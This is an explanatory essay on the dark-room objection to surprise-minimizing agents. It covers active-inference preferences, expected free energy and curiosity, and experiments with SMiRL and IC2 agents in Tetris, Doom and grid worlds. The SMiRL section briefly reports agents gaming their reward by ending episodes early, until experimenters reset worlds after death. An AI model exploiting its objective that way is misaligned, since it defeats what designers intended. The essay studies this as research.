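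Baltieri and Buckley traced the paradox mainly to the assumption that agents should have accurate models, and giving up that assumption removes part of the puzzle about revision. Without it, there is no reason for a starving animal to correct its prediction of plenty, which is useful because it is false. But a model can be inaccurate in many ways, and only a few of them would send an animal to look for food. Torresan and Baltieri's later paper with Kanai cites this work in arguing that goal-directed behavior does not follow from minimizing free energy alone, so someone has to specify the preferences.

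### Any reward can become a preference

A short calculation shows how much freedom the designer has. Let r(o) be any reward for an observation *o*, and define the prior preference as

P(o) = exp(r(o)) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(r(o)) over all the observations, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The surprisal of an observation is then

−ln P(o) = ln Z − r(o)

Any finite reward r(o) on a finite set of observations can be converted into a preferred distribution P(o) = exp(r(o))/Z, where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Z is the same for every observation, so an agent that minimizes average surprisal under P also maximizes average reward. If darkness has a reward of 3 and the four outside signals have 0, the agent's preferred probability of darkness is 0.83. If darkness has a reward of −3, it is 0.01. A preferred distribution can also be converted into a reward by using ln P(o)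 as the reward.

In *Active inference*, Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019) tried the conversion on FrozenLake, a standard test for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn to maximize a numerical reward. In their version, the agent had up to 15 moves on a 3×3 grid to reach a Frisbee without falling into a hole. The Frisbee was on one of two squares and the hole on the other. They set the agent's preferences at 4 nats for the reward and −4 for the penalty, so it expected the reward e⁸ (nearly 3,000) times as strongly as the penalty. When the Frisbee stayed in one place, the agent averaged 99.9 out of 100. An agent with no preferences scored 50, because it explored the hole as readily as the Frisbee.

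The experimenters then varied the rewards and translated each set into preferences. Whenever the Frisbee carried a reward, the active-inference agent behaved almost identically to a reinforcement-learning agent that also tracked its uncertainty. When the Frisbee was worth nothing and only the hole mattered, both agents moved in circles until they ran out of moves. Neither could rule out a hole on either square, so they avoided both. This is about as close to staying in a dark room as the task allows, and it resulted from the rewards the experimenters chose.

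Sajid, Ball and colleagues note that an agent that matches a distribution aims to experience each outcome in proportion to its probability, whereas one that maximizes reward always aims for the best outcome. If two outcomes have rewards of 1 and 0, the corresponding preferred probabilities are 73% and 27%. Multiplying both rewards by ten makes no difference to a maximizer but raises the 73% to more than 99.99%. The designer of a distribution-matching agent therefore has to choose how strong a preference is as well as what it favors. The two agents differ less as the rewards are scaled up. Torresan and colleagues cite a proof by Da Costa and others that under certain conditions minimizing expected free energy also maximizes reward.

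People who build these agents routinely use this connection. In *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (2022), a review of active inference in deep learning, Mazzaglia and colleagues describe systems in which the agent observes its reward as it does anything else, and the designer makes the highest reward the preferred observation. They warn that this works well only in well-engineered environments, because rewards aren't naturally available. In *Prior Preference Learning from Experts* (2021), Shin, Kim and Hwang propose having the agent learn its preferences from experts instead. In both cases, the agent's goals come from outside the theory.

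Active inference still partly specifies how an agent should pursue its ends, particularly how it should weigh them against gaining information, but the formalism alone doesn't determine what those ends are. Knowing that an agent minimizes expected free energy, like knowing that it maximizes reward, isn't enough to predict whether it will look for the Frisbee or the hole.

### One destination, four sets of preferences

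A designer who knows where an agent should go must still decide how to specify its preferences. Torresan and colleagues trained agents to cross a 3×3 grid from the top left corner to the bottom right, and varied only their preferences. "Hard" preferences put nearly all the probability on one square, while "soft" ones spread it according to distance from that square. Some agents also had "goal shaping", meaning a different preferred square for each step along a route. For the others, the preferred square was always the final corner. They trained ten agents of each of the four kinds, and gave each agent 200 five-step episodes to learn how its moves worked.

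The agents with hard preferences and goal shaping did best, and all ten reached the corner in every episode from the eighth onward. Those with soft preferences and goal shaping took longer and occasionally failed in later episodes. The agents without goal shaping were less reliable, with a success rate that fell sharply around the 50th episode and then recovered to at least 60% in most episodes. But they eventually discovered all six routes to the corner, whereas the shaped agents mostly kept to one. Torresan and colleagues suggest that having found several routes might help the unshaped agents if one were blocked, though they did not test this.

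The unshaped agents had trouble partly because they sometimes favored plans precisely because they didn't know where those plans led. Suppose the preference distribution gives the corner 92% and each of the other eight squares 1%. If the agent knows a plan will end on a wrong square, the plan has a divergence of 6.64 bits from these preferences. If the agent has no idea where a plan leads and considers every square equally likely, the divergence is only 2.75 bits. The second plan scores better because its prediction leaves some chance of reaching the corner. Favoring such plans caused mistakes, but it also produced some exploration, since the agents learned where the plans led by trying them.

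Torresan and colleagues conclude that specifying preferences is effectively the same task as designing a reward function. They also think that whether the signal is called "reward" or "preferences" may matter less than how the agent uses it.

### Agents that learn what they prefer

An agent might instead learn its preferences from experience, so that nobody has to choose them. Sajid, Ball and colleagues tested this on the frozen lake. The agent's preferences were a tally of the outcomes it had observed, starting at 1 for each, so the more often it observed an outcome, the more it preferred it. In some runs it fell into the hole first and couldn't climb out, so it kept observing the hole until the episode ended and came to prefer holes. In other runs it kept finding the Frisbee and came to prefer that. When the agent could also learn about the lake, it explored at first but soon came to prefer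 hiding in the hole, and after five trials it went straight there.

The same thing happened to the agent locked in the dark room, but here the agent was not confined. Sajid, Ball and colleagues don't regard this as a failure, because they count an agent as successful if it can learn and maintain a consistent set of behaviors. They say that hole-seeking agents do persist over time. But the simulated hole did the agent no harm and a new episode always followed, whereas an animal that sought out holes in a real frozen lake would not survive long.

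*Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning* (Sajid, Tigas and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to larger worlds. The agents used neural networks to learn a model of their surroundings. The experimenters then fixed the model and let only the preferences change over 50 episodes. The agents again started with flat preferences and received no reward for any particular behavior. On a larger frozen lake, the experimenters either left the map alone or changed it at intervals, and measured how much an agent's path differed from one episode to the next.

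When the map never changed, agents that learned preferences over states settled into a small part of the lake. They saw similar things in every episode and grew steadily more confident that these were what they preferred. When the map changed every 20 steps, they explored the most and took long routes away from the start. When it changed at every step, they again stopped exploring. They had come to prefer two locations and went directly to one or the other, whatever the map looked like.

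In a second test, the agents moved around a small three-dimensional room with grey walls and colored floor tiles. The floor kept switching between its original layout and random ones, but the agents developed a strong preference for looking at the blank walls, which are much like the dark room of the original objection. Those that started next to a wall stayed there. Sajid, Tigas and colleagues think this happened because the agents quickly accumulated experience of grey, the room allowed few arrangements, and the agents' model already predicted the room well. The agents' planning score rewarded gaining information, but there was presumably little left to learn.

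Sajid, Tigas and colleagues acknowledge that a designer who leaves out the reward function gives up control over what the agent does. They say their method would be unsuitable for systems such as autonomous vehicles unless someone supervised the learning and established precise preferences. As the grey-wall agents show, learning from frequency gives an agent goals of a kind, but those goals are whatever was common in its surroundings.

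### Goals, constraints or confident predictions

Torresan and colleagues' comparison with rewards seems right for existing agents with fixed preferences. Such an agent judges every plan by its preference distribution, which it doesn't derive from any other aim, so the preferences meet the definition of final goals. With goal shaping, even the squares along the route count as final goals in this sense, because the agent scores each one directly and doesn't choose it as a way to the corner. If an agent of this kind gathered resources or protected itself, it would not be doing so without final goals. Instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with many different final goals would pursue some of the same means, could explain its behavior.

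Van de Cruys and colleagues hold that a prediction works as a goal only while it has high precision. This is more plausible for people than for these agents. People's goals do fade, as the child's idea of herself as a math whiz does, and a fixed table of preferences can't represent that. But a theory that explains goals by their precision must also distinguish a precise goal from a precise forecast, and the prisoner's certainty about her cell suggests that precision alone won't do so.

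Other defenders describe the expectations as conditions a creature must meet to persist. *The Dark Side of the Predictive Mind* (2015), a post on the Brains blog, presents reducing prediction error as a way for creatures to survive in changing surroundings. They may therefore have evolved to "predict" food, water and general flourishing. On this view, the expectations are not arbitrary additions by a theorist, because an animal with very different ones would not have survived.

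This may well explain why animals have the preferences they do, but it doesn't show that they aren't goals. A fox hunting voles isn't trying to meet a condition for the existence of foxes, and natural selection could just as well have given it an ordinary desire for voles. The condition is also loose, since the Homeostatic Room would keep a person alive and most people would still want to leave. Nor does survival explain the simulated agents' preferences, because they had no bodies to keep alive. The experimenters gave the Frisbee-seekers their fixed preferences, while the agents that stared at the wall acquired preferences from what they saw.

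## Does curiosity lead a surprise-minimizing agent out of the room?

An agent that doesn't mind the dark can still have a reason to leave a dark room. If it doesn't know what is outside, it can go and look, and what it learns may spare it surprises later. This is the second main reply to the dark-room objection, and Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) offer it in *Curious Inferences* as an answer to Sun and Firestone.

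The argument that curiosity leads the agent out of the room depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Leaving may raise prediction error for a while, so an agent concerned only with the next moment should stay where it is. But an agent that has to keep its error low over a long future will act better throughout that future if it understands its surroundings, so it should reduce its uncertainty now, even if that means some surprise.

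Seth and colleagues deny that this merely redefines "surprise". They say one can write the idea as a formula, called expected free energy, and derive predictions from it, such as where people will move their eyes.

### What expected free energy rewards

An active-inference agent computes the expected free energy G of each plan π and favors plans with low scores:

G(π) = E[−ln P(o)] − E[KL[Q(s|o,π) || Q(s|π)]]

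E is an average over the observations the agent expects from the plan. In the first term, P(o) is the agent's prior preferences, so the term is the average surprisal of those observations under these preferences. It measures how far the plan is expected to depart from what the agent prefers.

The second term is epistemic value, or expected information gain. Q(s|π) is what the agent would believe about the hidden states if it followed the plan without making an observation, and Q(s|o,π) is what it would believe after making one. The more the observation is expected to change these beliefs, the more the term lowers the score. *Mind Dreamer* (2026) derives this form step by step and writes epistemic value as the mutual information between hidden states and observations, which is the number of bits of information that one gives about the other.

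Epistemic value is zero if the agent already knows the hidden state or if the observation doesn't depend on that state. It can't exceed the entropy of the agent's beliefs about the state, because an observation can't be expected to remove more uncertainty than the agent has.

The same score has another form:

G(π) = KL[Q(o|π) || P(o)] + E[H(o|s)]

The first term, called risk, measures how far the predicted observations are from the preferred ones. It is essentially the score that Schwartenbeck and colleagues proposed in 2013. The second term, ambiguity, is the average entropy of the observations given the hidden state. It measures how unpredictable the agent's view would be even if it knew what was there. For example, ambiguity is high when the agent looks through a foggy window.

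Curiosity is still present in this form, though less obvious. The risk term includes a bonus for the variety of observations a plan would bring, and the ambiguity term subtracts the part of that variety that is only noise. The remainder is the information the plan would provide.

Some theorists define the preferences over hidden states instead of observations, and *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (2026) warns against treating the two versions of risk as interchangeable. For example, if an agent strongly prefers one of two rooms that look identical but expects to be in the other, its risk is large over states but zero over observations.

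### One look outside

Suppose an agent is in a dark room and thinks there is a 50% chance of food outside. If it goes out, it will see at once whether the food is there. Its fixed preferences give a probability of 0.25 to darkness, 0.70 to food and 0.05 to being outside without food.

If the agent stays, it will certainly observe darkness, which has a surprise of −log₂(0.25), or 2.00 bits, and it will learn nothing. If it leaves, it is equally likely to find food (0.51 bits) or no food (4.32 bits), for an average surprise of 2.42 bits. On preferences alone, it should stay. But leaving also gives the agent 1 bit of information by revealing whether there is food. Subtracting that bit reduces the score for leaving to 1.42 bits, below the 2.00 bits for staying, so the agent leaves.

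The other form gives the same answer. Leaving has a risk of 1.42 bits, which is the divergence of a 50-50 prediction from the preferences, and no ambiguity, because the agent would see clearly.

If the agent finds food outside, its surprise there is 0.51 bits a moment, so it stays. If it finds no food, its surprise is 4.32 bits a moment and it has nothing more to learn there, so it returns to the dark room. It has learned that there was no food, but it has not changed anything outside. It then stays in the room unless it has some reason to think that food has since arrived.

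Other preferences keep the agent indoors from the start:

| Preference for dark, food, no food | Staying (bits) | Leaving, before information (bits) | Leaving, after information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.70, 0.05 | 2.00 | 2.42 | 1.42 |
| 0.40, 0.55, 0.05 | 1.32 | 2.59 | 1.59 |
| 0.50, 0.45, 0.05 | 1.00 | 2.74 | 1.74 |

All three agents are equally ignorant and would learn the same amount by leaving, but only one of them leaves. The agent in the middle row prefers food to darkness but still doesn't go to look for it. So curiosity gets an agent out of the room only if the information it would gain outweighs the room's advantage, and in a world that doesn't change, the agent eventually has nothing left to learn.

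These scores look only one move ahead, whereas Seth and colleagues' argument is about the long run. Looking further ahead can lead the agent out even without any credit for information. Suppose the agent in the top row considers two moments, ignores epistemic value, and knows that it can choose its second move after seeing what is outside. Two moments in the dark score 4.00 bits. Going out scores 2.42 bits at first, then 0.51 bits if the agent stays with the food or 2.00 if it returns to the dark. The total for going out averages 3.68 bits, which is lower than 4.00, so the agent leaves because what it learns will probably be useful.

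This is a good argument for exploring, but it also depends on the agent's preferences. For the agent in the bottom row, even guaranteed food scores worse than darkness, at 1.15 bits against 1.00, so it would stay in the room no matter how far ahead it looked.

### The fiftieth ride

Sun and Firestone object that some things that draw people out of dark rooms, such as riding rollercoasters and reading poetry, don't improve their predictions even in the long run. Seth and colleagues reply that this objection no longer holds once one considers action, because an agent that can change its future has to learn about that future.

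That works for a first ride, but someone on her fiftieth ride on the same rollercoaster knows every drop, so her expected information gain must be close to zero. If she still queues for an hour, expected free energy can explain it only through the other term, by giving her a prior preference for rollercoasters. This is the earlier reply, that she expects a life with rollercoasters in it, and curiosity adds nothing to it. Poetry is a better case for the defenders, since a reader may still learn something from a good poem on the tenth reading.

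Seth and colleagues partly concede the point. They ask whether their approach will extend to rollercoasters and poetry, and answer, "In the details, perhaps not." They don't count this as a failure, because they regard the free-energy principle as a framework whose value lies in the testable hypotheses it generates. But the objection was to the claim that minimizing surprise explains everything we do. Rollercoasters are less of a problem for the narrower claim that it explains much of our looking around.

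### Where the information term comes from

Seth and colleagues also claim that the epistemic terms arise naturally from the mathematics "instead of being bolted on ad hoc". This matters because if a designer has to add curiosity to a surprise-minimizing agent, the agent leaves the room because of a second drive, and the theory no longer has the single mechanism that made it attractive.

Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, who co-wrote the letter, reached a less comfortable answer in another paper the same year, *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2020). The paper starts from the usual argument for the formula, which is that an agent that minimizes free energy must expect to go on doing so, since otherwise it would choose plans that raised its free energy. It should therefore choose plans that will have low free energy in the future, and because it hasn't seen that future yet, it has to average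 over what it might observe. Theorists then usually assume that this average is expected free energy.

Millidge and colleagues argue that another quantity has a better claim to be the free energy of the future. They require it to have the two properties that make variational free energy useful. It should compare the agent's belief after an observation with its generative model, and it should never be lower than average surprisal. If P*(o,s) is the model with the agent's preferences built in, the two candidates are:

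Free energy of the future = E[ln Q(s|o) − ln P*(o,s)]

Expected free energy = E[ln Q(s|π) − ln P*(o,s)]

The formulas differ only in that the upper one uses the agent's belief after it has seen the observation, as variational free energy does, and the lower one uses its belief beforehand. Their values differ by the expected information gain. Millidge and colleagues conclude that the epistemic term in expected free energy is "present by construction" and does not come from variational inference.

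In the food example, the free energy of the future is 2.00 bits for staying in the room and 2.42 bits for leaving, so an agent with the top row's preferences that minimized it one move ahead would stay. If the agent minimized expected free energy instead, it would leave, because expected free energy subtracts 1 bit from the value for leaving.

Millidge and colleagues go further and say that an agent minimizing the free energy of the future would explore as little as possible, because one can rearrange the formula so that information gain appears as a penalty. This claim is too strong for the example, where the preferences are about observations and the agent's beliefs are exact. Another term then cancels the penalty and leaves the agent indifferent to information, which is still enough to keep it in the dark room.

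The requirement about surprisal also matters. When the agent's beliefs are accurate, expected free energy is usually lower than average surprisal, so reducing it doesn't necessarily limit surprisal. The agent that leaves the room has lower expected free energy than the one that stays (1.42 bits against 2.00) but higher expected surprisal (2.42 bits against 2.00).

So the letter can't be entirely right that each way of extending free energy into the future, for which it cites this paper, has an exploratory term. The claim is easier to defend if it refers to the free energy of the expected future, which Millidge and colleagues propose as a replacement. This is the divergence between the future the agent predicts and the future it desires, covering both states and observations. It contains the same information term and becomes ordinary variational free energy once an observation has arrived,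 so an agent could use one objective for perceiving and planning.

Wanting the predicted future to match a desired one seems a sensible aim for an agent, but it is less clear why a system that minimizes surprise should have that aim. Millidge and colleagues leave open which objective, if any, the free-energy principle requires. They also limit their result to models with discrete time steps and say the connections may look different in continuous time.

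They suspect that a proper account of exploration needs a model in which time steps depend on one another, so that an agent can gather information now and use it later. The two-moment calculation above is a small example of such a model. It supports part of Seth and colleagues' argument, because the agent explores without anyone adding a bonus for information. But the agent explores only as far as it expects the information to be useful, and Sun and Firestone think this kind of exploration doesn't explain why people ride rollercoasters.

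### Attempts to supply a derivation

Later work has mostly tried to give expected free energy a better foundation. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) starts from a system organizing itself toward a steady state. It replaces the usual generative model with the steady-state distribution and derives an expected free energy that is never lower than surprisal and equals it at the steady state. This provides the missing upper bound on surprisal, but only as a description of systems already moving toward their characteristic states. It doesn't explain why someone building an agent should use the formula to choose the agent's next action.

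*Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) traces the formula to a version of the free-energy principle that applies to whole paths through time. It also presents expected free energy as a combination of two established ideas: Bayesian decision theory, a method for choosing the action with the best expected result, and optimal experimental design, a method for choosing the most informative observation. This is a good reason to use the formula but a weaker reason to think that curiosity follows from avoiding surprise, since a designer could combine the same two ideas without mentioning surprise. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) still describes expected free energy as the variational free energy an agent expects to have, an identification that Millidge and colleagues dispute.

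*Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024) examines whether the various formulas in the literature all follow from one definition. They do follow from one starting point, but nobody has justified it, and it restricts what an agent can prefer. In the earlier heater example, a warm signal is only 90% likely even if the heater is certainly on, so the agent can't consistently have a 99% preference for a warm signal. Another starting point has been justified, but it yields only two of the formulas, one of which is risk over states plus ambiguity. In its later journal version, *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* also discusses a proposed unification that uses the free-energy principle, but for the special case of systems without random fluctuations.

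The most developed recent approach keeps variational free energy as the objective and changes the model. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2025) proves that if a designer adds certain "epistemic priors" to an agent's generative model, its variational free energy becomes the average expected free energy of its plans plus a complexity term, which penalizes beliefs that stray from the original model. One of these priors gives a plan a higher initial probability the more uncertain its resulting states are. In the food example, if the state is what the agent finds around it, leaving has 1 bit of uncertainty and staying has none, so the agent would start out believing that it is twice as likely to leave as to stay.

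The original proof did not show how to find the minimum. *A Message Passing Realization of Expected Free Energy Minimization* (2025) supplies an algorithm for this. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) extends the method to agents that are still learning how their world works, using priors that favor observations likely to change the agents' estimates.

An agent of this kind does minimize variational free energy, and it is curious because its designer gave it a prior belief that it will do informative things. A designer could make an agent seek Frisbees in the same way, by giving it a strong expectation of Frisbees. Without the added priors, the objective doesn't produce the information term. The theorem therefore shows that curiosity is compatible with minimizing free energy, which Millidge and colleagues never denied, but it doesn't refute their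 point about where the curiosity comes from.

### Agents that chose the predictable option

A sign error in a formula like this can turn curiosity into its opposite. In *Deconstructing deep active inference*, Champion, Grześ and colleagues (2023) built agents from neural networks and tested them on a task in which the agent sees an image of a simple shape and moves it up, down, left or right. The agent earns a reward for moving the shape across the bottom line near the correct corner. It loses points for going to the wrong corner or failing to cross the line within 50 moves.

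Over 500,000 training steps, a standard reinforcement-learning agent collected a total reward of about 50,000, while agents that moved at random ended at about −7,000. An agent with Champion and colleagues' architecture also solved the task when it maximized only reward, but when it minimized expected free energy, it failed and almost always chose "down".

The agent had learned to predict what happens when a shape moves down, but it had too little experience of the other moves to predict them well. Moving straight down earned nothing on average, because shapes started on the left as often as on the right. The other moves on their own never crossed the line, so they ended in a penalty. Moving down was therefore the best of the habits that kept the agent's world predictable. In another test, the experimenters trained agents on reward alone for 200,000 steps and then added the information term.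 Even at 1% of its full strength, the term sharply reduced the rewards.

Champion and colleagues blame this on a term meant to make the agent explore. But as they implemented it, the term is the divergence between the state the agent predicted and the state it inferred after seeing the next image, and the agent minimizes that divergence. An agent pursuing epistemic value would seek out large changes of belief, whereas this agent avoided them. The result is therefore not much evidence about curiosity, but it is good evidence that an agent rewarded for predictability will find something like a dark room, even when another option offers more reward.

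They also tried other versions of the information term. One had the right sign, since it favored moves that would take the agent from uncertainty to confidence, but that agent's training broke down numerically a little over halfway through. No agent with any version of the term solved the task. The most successful reward-maximizing agent with the same architecture explored by making some of its moves at random.

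The formula itself may cause some of the trouble. In a separate calculation without neural networks, Champion and colleagues found that epistemic value works as intended when the agent's predictions and its model start from the same assumptions. When those assumptions differ, the term can favor observations that change the agent's beliefs less. They conclude that how best to write the term for agents based on neural networks is still an open question.

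In *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)*, Pazem, Krumm and colleagues (2024) identified the dark-room problem in their theoretical analysis and avoided it before running their agents. Their agent stores its model as a graph that people can read, and it strengthens the links that lead to correct predictions. It first explores to learn its surroundings and later receives a goal. To help the agent reduce its prediction errors while exploring, Pazem and colleagues had it prefer whatever its model predicted on average across its possible actions.

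With those preferences, the expected free energy of an action becomes the divergence between what that action would lead to and what the agent's actions lead to on average. Suppose the agent stays put 90% of the time and goes next door 10% of the time, and each action always works. Staying scores −log₂(0.9), or 0.15 bits, and going next door scores 3.32 bits. An agent that minimizes this score keeps doing what it usually does, and the more often it repeats that action, the lower the action's score becomes. Pazem and colleagues recognized this as the dark-room problem.

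Their remedy was to change the sign of the parameter that multiplies expected free energy when the agent turns scores into probabilities of acting. The parameter is normally negative, so the agent favors actions with low scores. They made it positive for the wandering phase, so the agent favored actions with high scores. The trained agents then learned both test environments, a timed-response task and a grid in which different places could look the same.

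But an agent that seeks high expected free energy is no longer minimizing it. The same change has the opposite effect with ordinary preferences. Pazem and colleagues say that a positive parameter then keeps the agent in a known region. The sign of the parameter that leads an agent out of the room therefore depends on the preferences its designer gives it.

### The unpredictable screen

An agent that is too curious can fail in the opposite way, by sitting in front of a screen that shows random pictures. Pazem and colleagues describe this "curiosity trap". An agent may be uncertain about an outcome because it hasn't learned enough, or because the outcome is random. If it seeks uncertainty without distinguishing between the two, it will keep choosing random outcomes, even though seeing them doesn't help it predict the next one.

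A score that rewards variety has this weakness. Schwartenbeck and colleagues treat variety of outcomes as a form of exploration, and suggest this is why people like to vary their chocolate bars more than their cars, since the bars are all about equally good. Suppose an agent can sit in the dark or watch a screen that shows one of four pictures at random, and it assigns a preference of 0.20 to darkness and to each picture. Every observation then has a surprise of 2.32 bits. Their score, where lower is better, subtracts 2 bits for the screen's variety, so watching the screen scores 0.32 bits and sitting in the dark scores 2.32.

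Ambiguity should prevent this. If the agent's model treats the pictures as noise that reveals nothing about any hidden state, ambiguity adds back the 2 bits, and expected free energy is 2.32 bits either way. The replacement that Millidge and colleagues propose lacks this protection. They note that it also favors situations where the agent is unsure what it will observe, and count this as an added incentive to explore.

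The protection also fails if the model represents each picture as a hidden state of the screen. The agent then learns 2 bits about the current state every time it looks, and watching scores 0.32 bits again. A designer could instead reward the agent only for learning how its world works, such as the odds of each picture. That reward would fade as the agent learned the odds, so the screen would no longer hold the agent there, but the reward would also fade everywhere else once the agent knew its surroundings.

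## What have agents trained to minimize surprise done?

The agents described so far had prior preferences, a bonus for information, or both, so it is hard to tell what avoiding surprise contributed by itself. Between 2019 and 2021, two overlapping teams tested this more directly. They used reinforcement learning to train agents, rewarding them for making something predictable instead of for completing a task. Some agents hid, some watched, and some took control, depending on what had to be predictable and how much the environment changed on its own.

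### Rewarding familiar states

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, proposed that an agent could learn useful behavior just by looking for order in a chaotic world. SMiRL stands for surprise-minimizing reinforcement learning. Training alternates between fitting a density model, which estimates how probable each state is given the states the agent has visited so far in the episode, and adjusting the agent's rule for choosing actions so that it reaches states the model considers probable. The reward for arriving in state *s* is

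r = ln p(s)

which is the surprisal with its sign reversed. Summed over an episode, average surprisal under the fitted model is never lower than the summed entropy of the states the agent visits, so reducing the surprisal puts a ceiling on the entropy.

The density model can be crude. For a game on a grid, it may just record how often each kind of object has occupied each square. The agent sees this record along with the state of the game, because otherwise it couldn't tell which states were familiar. Seeing the record also lets it plan, accepting some surprise now to settle somewhere more predictable later.

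A SMiRL agent has no fixed preferences about what it experiences. Like the agents of Sajid and colleagues that learned their preferences, it comes to favor whatever it has seen most, so one might expect it to settle for a hole or a blank wall too.

An invented example shows why that need not happen. Suppose a lamp comes on or goes off at random every moment, and the agent can press a switch that fixes it in one position. The agent predicts the lamp's state from a tally that starts at 1 for "on" and 1 for "off". If it does nothing for 100 moments, its total surprisal is about 102 bits. If it fixes the lamp at once, the first moment adds 1 bit, the next 0.58 and the one after that 0.42, and the 100-moment total is 6.7 bits. The agent therefore presses the switch, with no preference between on and off.

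Now suppose the lamp never flickered. Doing nothing already gives a total of 6.7 bits, and no action can improve on that, so the same reward that led the agent to the switch now gives it no reason to move.

### Tetris, Doom, a humanoid and a haunted house

Berseth and colleagues mostly chose worlds that get less orderly if the agent does nothing. In Tetris, for example, the pieces keep coming, and if the player places them badly, the pile grows and looks different at every step. Clearing rows keeps the board low, so it looks much the same from one moment to the next. The SMiRL agent learned to clear rows without receiving any reward for it.

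In *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues later reran the Tetris task with five random seeds. Their surprise-minimizing agent consistently survived to the 200-step limit, and it learned the game better than an agent trained on the game's own reward.

Berseth and colleagues tested agents in the video game Doom against enemies that throw fireballs, and the agents learned to avoid damage. A simulated humanoid learned to avoid falling, including on a treadmill and while constantly disturbed on a pedestal. In a maze called HauntedHouse, enemies chased the agent, which could escape through doors to a safe room that the enemies couldn't enter. The doors changed position between episodes, so getting to the safe room initially involved more surprise than staying put.

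All of these agents act, but not all of them control their surroundings. The Tetris player does in the sense used here, because it changes the board so that it varies less. The humanoid controls only its own body. Dodging a fireball doesn't stop the enemy from throwing another. The agent in the maze reaches a quiet room and stays there, while the enemies outside carry on as before. The maze agent's behavior is close to what the dark-room objection predicts, except that the agent has to work to reach the room.

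Some agents also learned a quicker way to avoid surprise, which was to end the episode. Berseth and colleagues prevented this by resetting the world after a death instead of stopping the run, and by using Doom's "god mode", which makes the player invulnerable. In the lamp example, even with the lamp fixed, the surprisal adds up to 6.7 bits over 100 moments but only 3.5 bits over ten. An agent that adds up its surprisal and can choose when to stop counting can therefore lower its total by dying early. So the survival skills in these experiments depend partly on how the experimenters treated death, as well as on the reward.

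### A world with a dark room in it

A SMiRL agent can also make its world look orderly by not looking at the disorderly parts. Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021) built a test for this in *Information is Power*. Their TwoRoom task has an empty "dark" room on the left and a "busy" room on the right, where colored particles move around. The agent can walk in four directions, do nothing, or "tag" a nearby particle, which permanently stops it. The large version is a 15-by-15 grid with five particles, of which the agent sees only the 5-by-5 area around it. The small version is a 5-by-5 grid with two particles and a 3-by-3 view. Each episode lasts 100 steps.

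Two added tasks give the agent a first-person view. In one, from Doom, the agent stands in the middle of a circular arena while monsters close in, and it can only turn left, turn right or shoot. In the other, a box bounces around a large room, and the agent can freeze it or trap it against a wall. In each task, the agent can intervene to make something predictable, or avoid seeing it by turning or walking away.

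The agent receives only images, so it needs to keep track of what is out of view. It learns a neural-network model that maintains a belief about the hidden state of the world and updates that belief at every step. If the agent sees a particle and then turns away, the belief should spread out over the places the particle could have reached.

A model like this is useful only if it represents the particles. Rhinehart and colleagues therefore trained a separate exploration policy, which they rewarded for going where seven versions of the model disagreed. They used this policy's experience to train the model. They evaluated a different policy, called the control policy, which learned from its own experience with one of the rewards below.

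### What exactly should be predictable?

SMiRL can be applied directly to the images the agent sees. The reward is then

r = ln p(o)

where p is the density model fitted to the observations so far. It is the raw version of surprise minimization that the dark-room objection has in mind, and an agent can earn it by finding a dull view.

The other rewards use beliefs about hidden states. Write Q(s) for the agent's current belief and A(s) for the average of all its beliefs so far in the episode. The certainty reward is the negative entropy of the current belief:

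r = −H[Q]

An agent earns this by knowing what is going on. It has nothing against change, provided it can follow the change.

The information-gain reward compares the current belief with P(s), the model's prediction just before the latest observation:

r = KL[Q(s) || P(s)]

It is high when the agent has just learned something it couldn't have predicted. Expected free energy also favors this kind of learning, but it is calculated before the learning happens.

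Rhinehart and colleagues call the next reward "niche creation", and it asks for beliefs that are stable over time:

r = E[ln A(s)]

E is the average under the current belief Q. To do well, the agent has to be certain of the state of the world, and the world has to stay in the state it has been in for most of the episode.

Their main method is IC2, short for intrinsic control via information capture. Its reward is

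r = −KL[Q(s) || A(s)]

which equals the niche-creation reward plus the entropy of the current belief. The extra term gives the agent some credit for being uncertain, and is there to encourage it to explore.

A toy version of the busy room makes the differences visible. Suppose there is one particle, which jumps at random among four squares. The agent can hide where it never sees the particle, watch it without interfering, or stop it. Once it has done one of these for a long time, and if its beliefs are exact, it earns the following reward per moment:

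| Reward (bits) | Hide | Watch | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable observations | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Certainty | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Information gain | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Niche creation | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| IC2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

An agent that wants predictable observations does equally well by hiding or by stopping the particle, and hiding takes less effort. An agent given the certainty reward does as well by watching the particle as by stopping it. Rewarding information gain favors watching and gives the agent a reason to leave the particle moving, because it can learn nothing more from a stopped particle.

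The core argument of *Information is Power* is that only niche creation makes stopping the particle strictly better than both hiding in the dark room and watching the particle. An agent that models what it can't see remains uncertain about the particle while it hides, so the dark room no longer removes the surprise. Watching doesn't remove it either, because the particle keeps moving. The agent has to go to the busy room and stop the particle.

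The last row fits this argument poorly. IC2 penalizes changes in belief, and a hiding agent that is always equally ignorant never changes its beliefs. So in the toy example, IC2 should be no better than raw surprise minimization at getting the agent out of the dark room.

### Hiding, watching and stopping

Rhinehart and colleagues evaluated each method after 5 million training steps, with 50 runs for each of three random seeds, or 150 runs in all. For comparison they included an agent that moved at random and an expert with privileged information. The expert followed a script in the rooms and trained on the game's own reward in Doom. These are the average results:

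| Reward | Particles stopped, small grid | Particles stopped, large grid | Particles in view, large grid | Box captured | Monsters killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable observations (SMiRL) | 25% | 11% | 9% | 46% | 7.6 |
| Certainty | 6% | 0% | 0% | 29% | 7.2 |
| Information gain | 0% | 26% | 23% | 57% | 0.2 |
| Niche creation | 50% | 0% | 0% | 39% | 10.0 |
| Niche creation plus information gain | 92% | 67% | 50% | 84% | 0.0 |
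| IC2 | 95% | 58% | 46% | 73% | 28.2 |
| Empowerment | 0% | 0% | 0% | 49% | 16.2 |
| Random moves | 61% | 27% | 14% | 54% | 14.2 |
| Expert | 98% | 89% | 46% | 95% | 28.0 |
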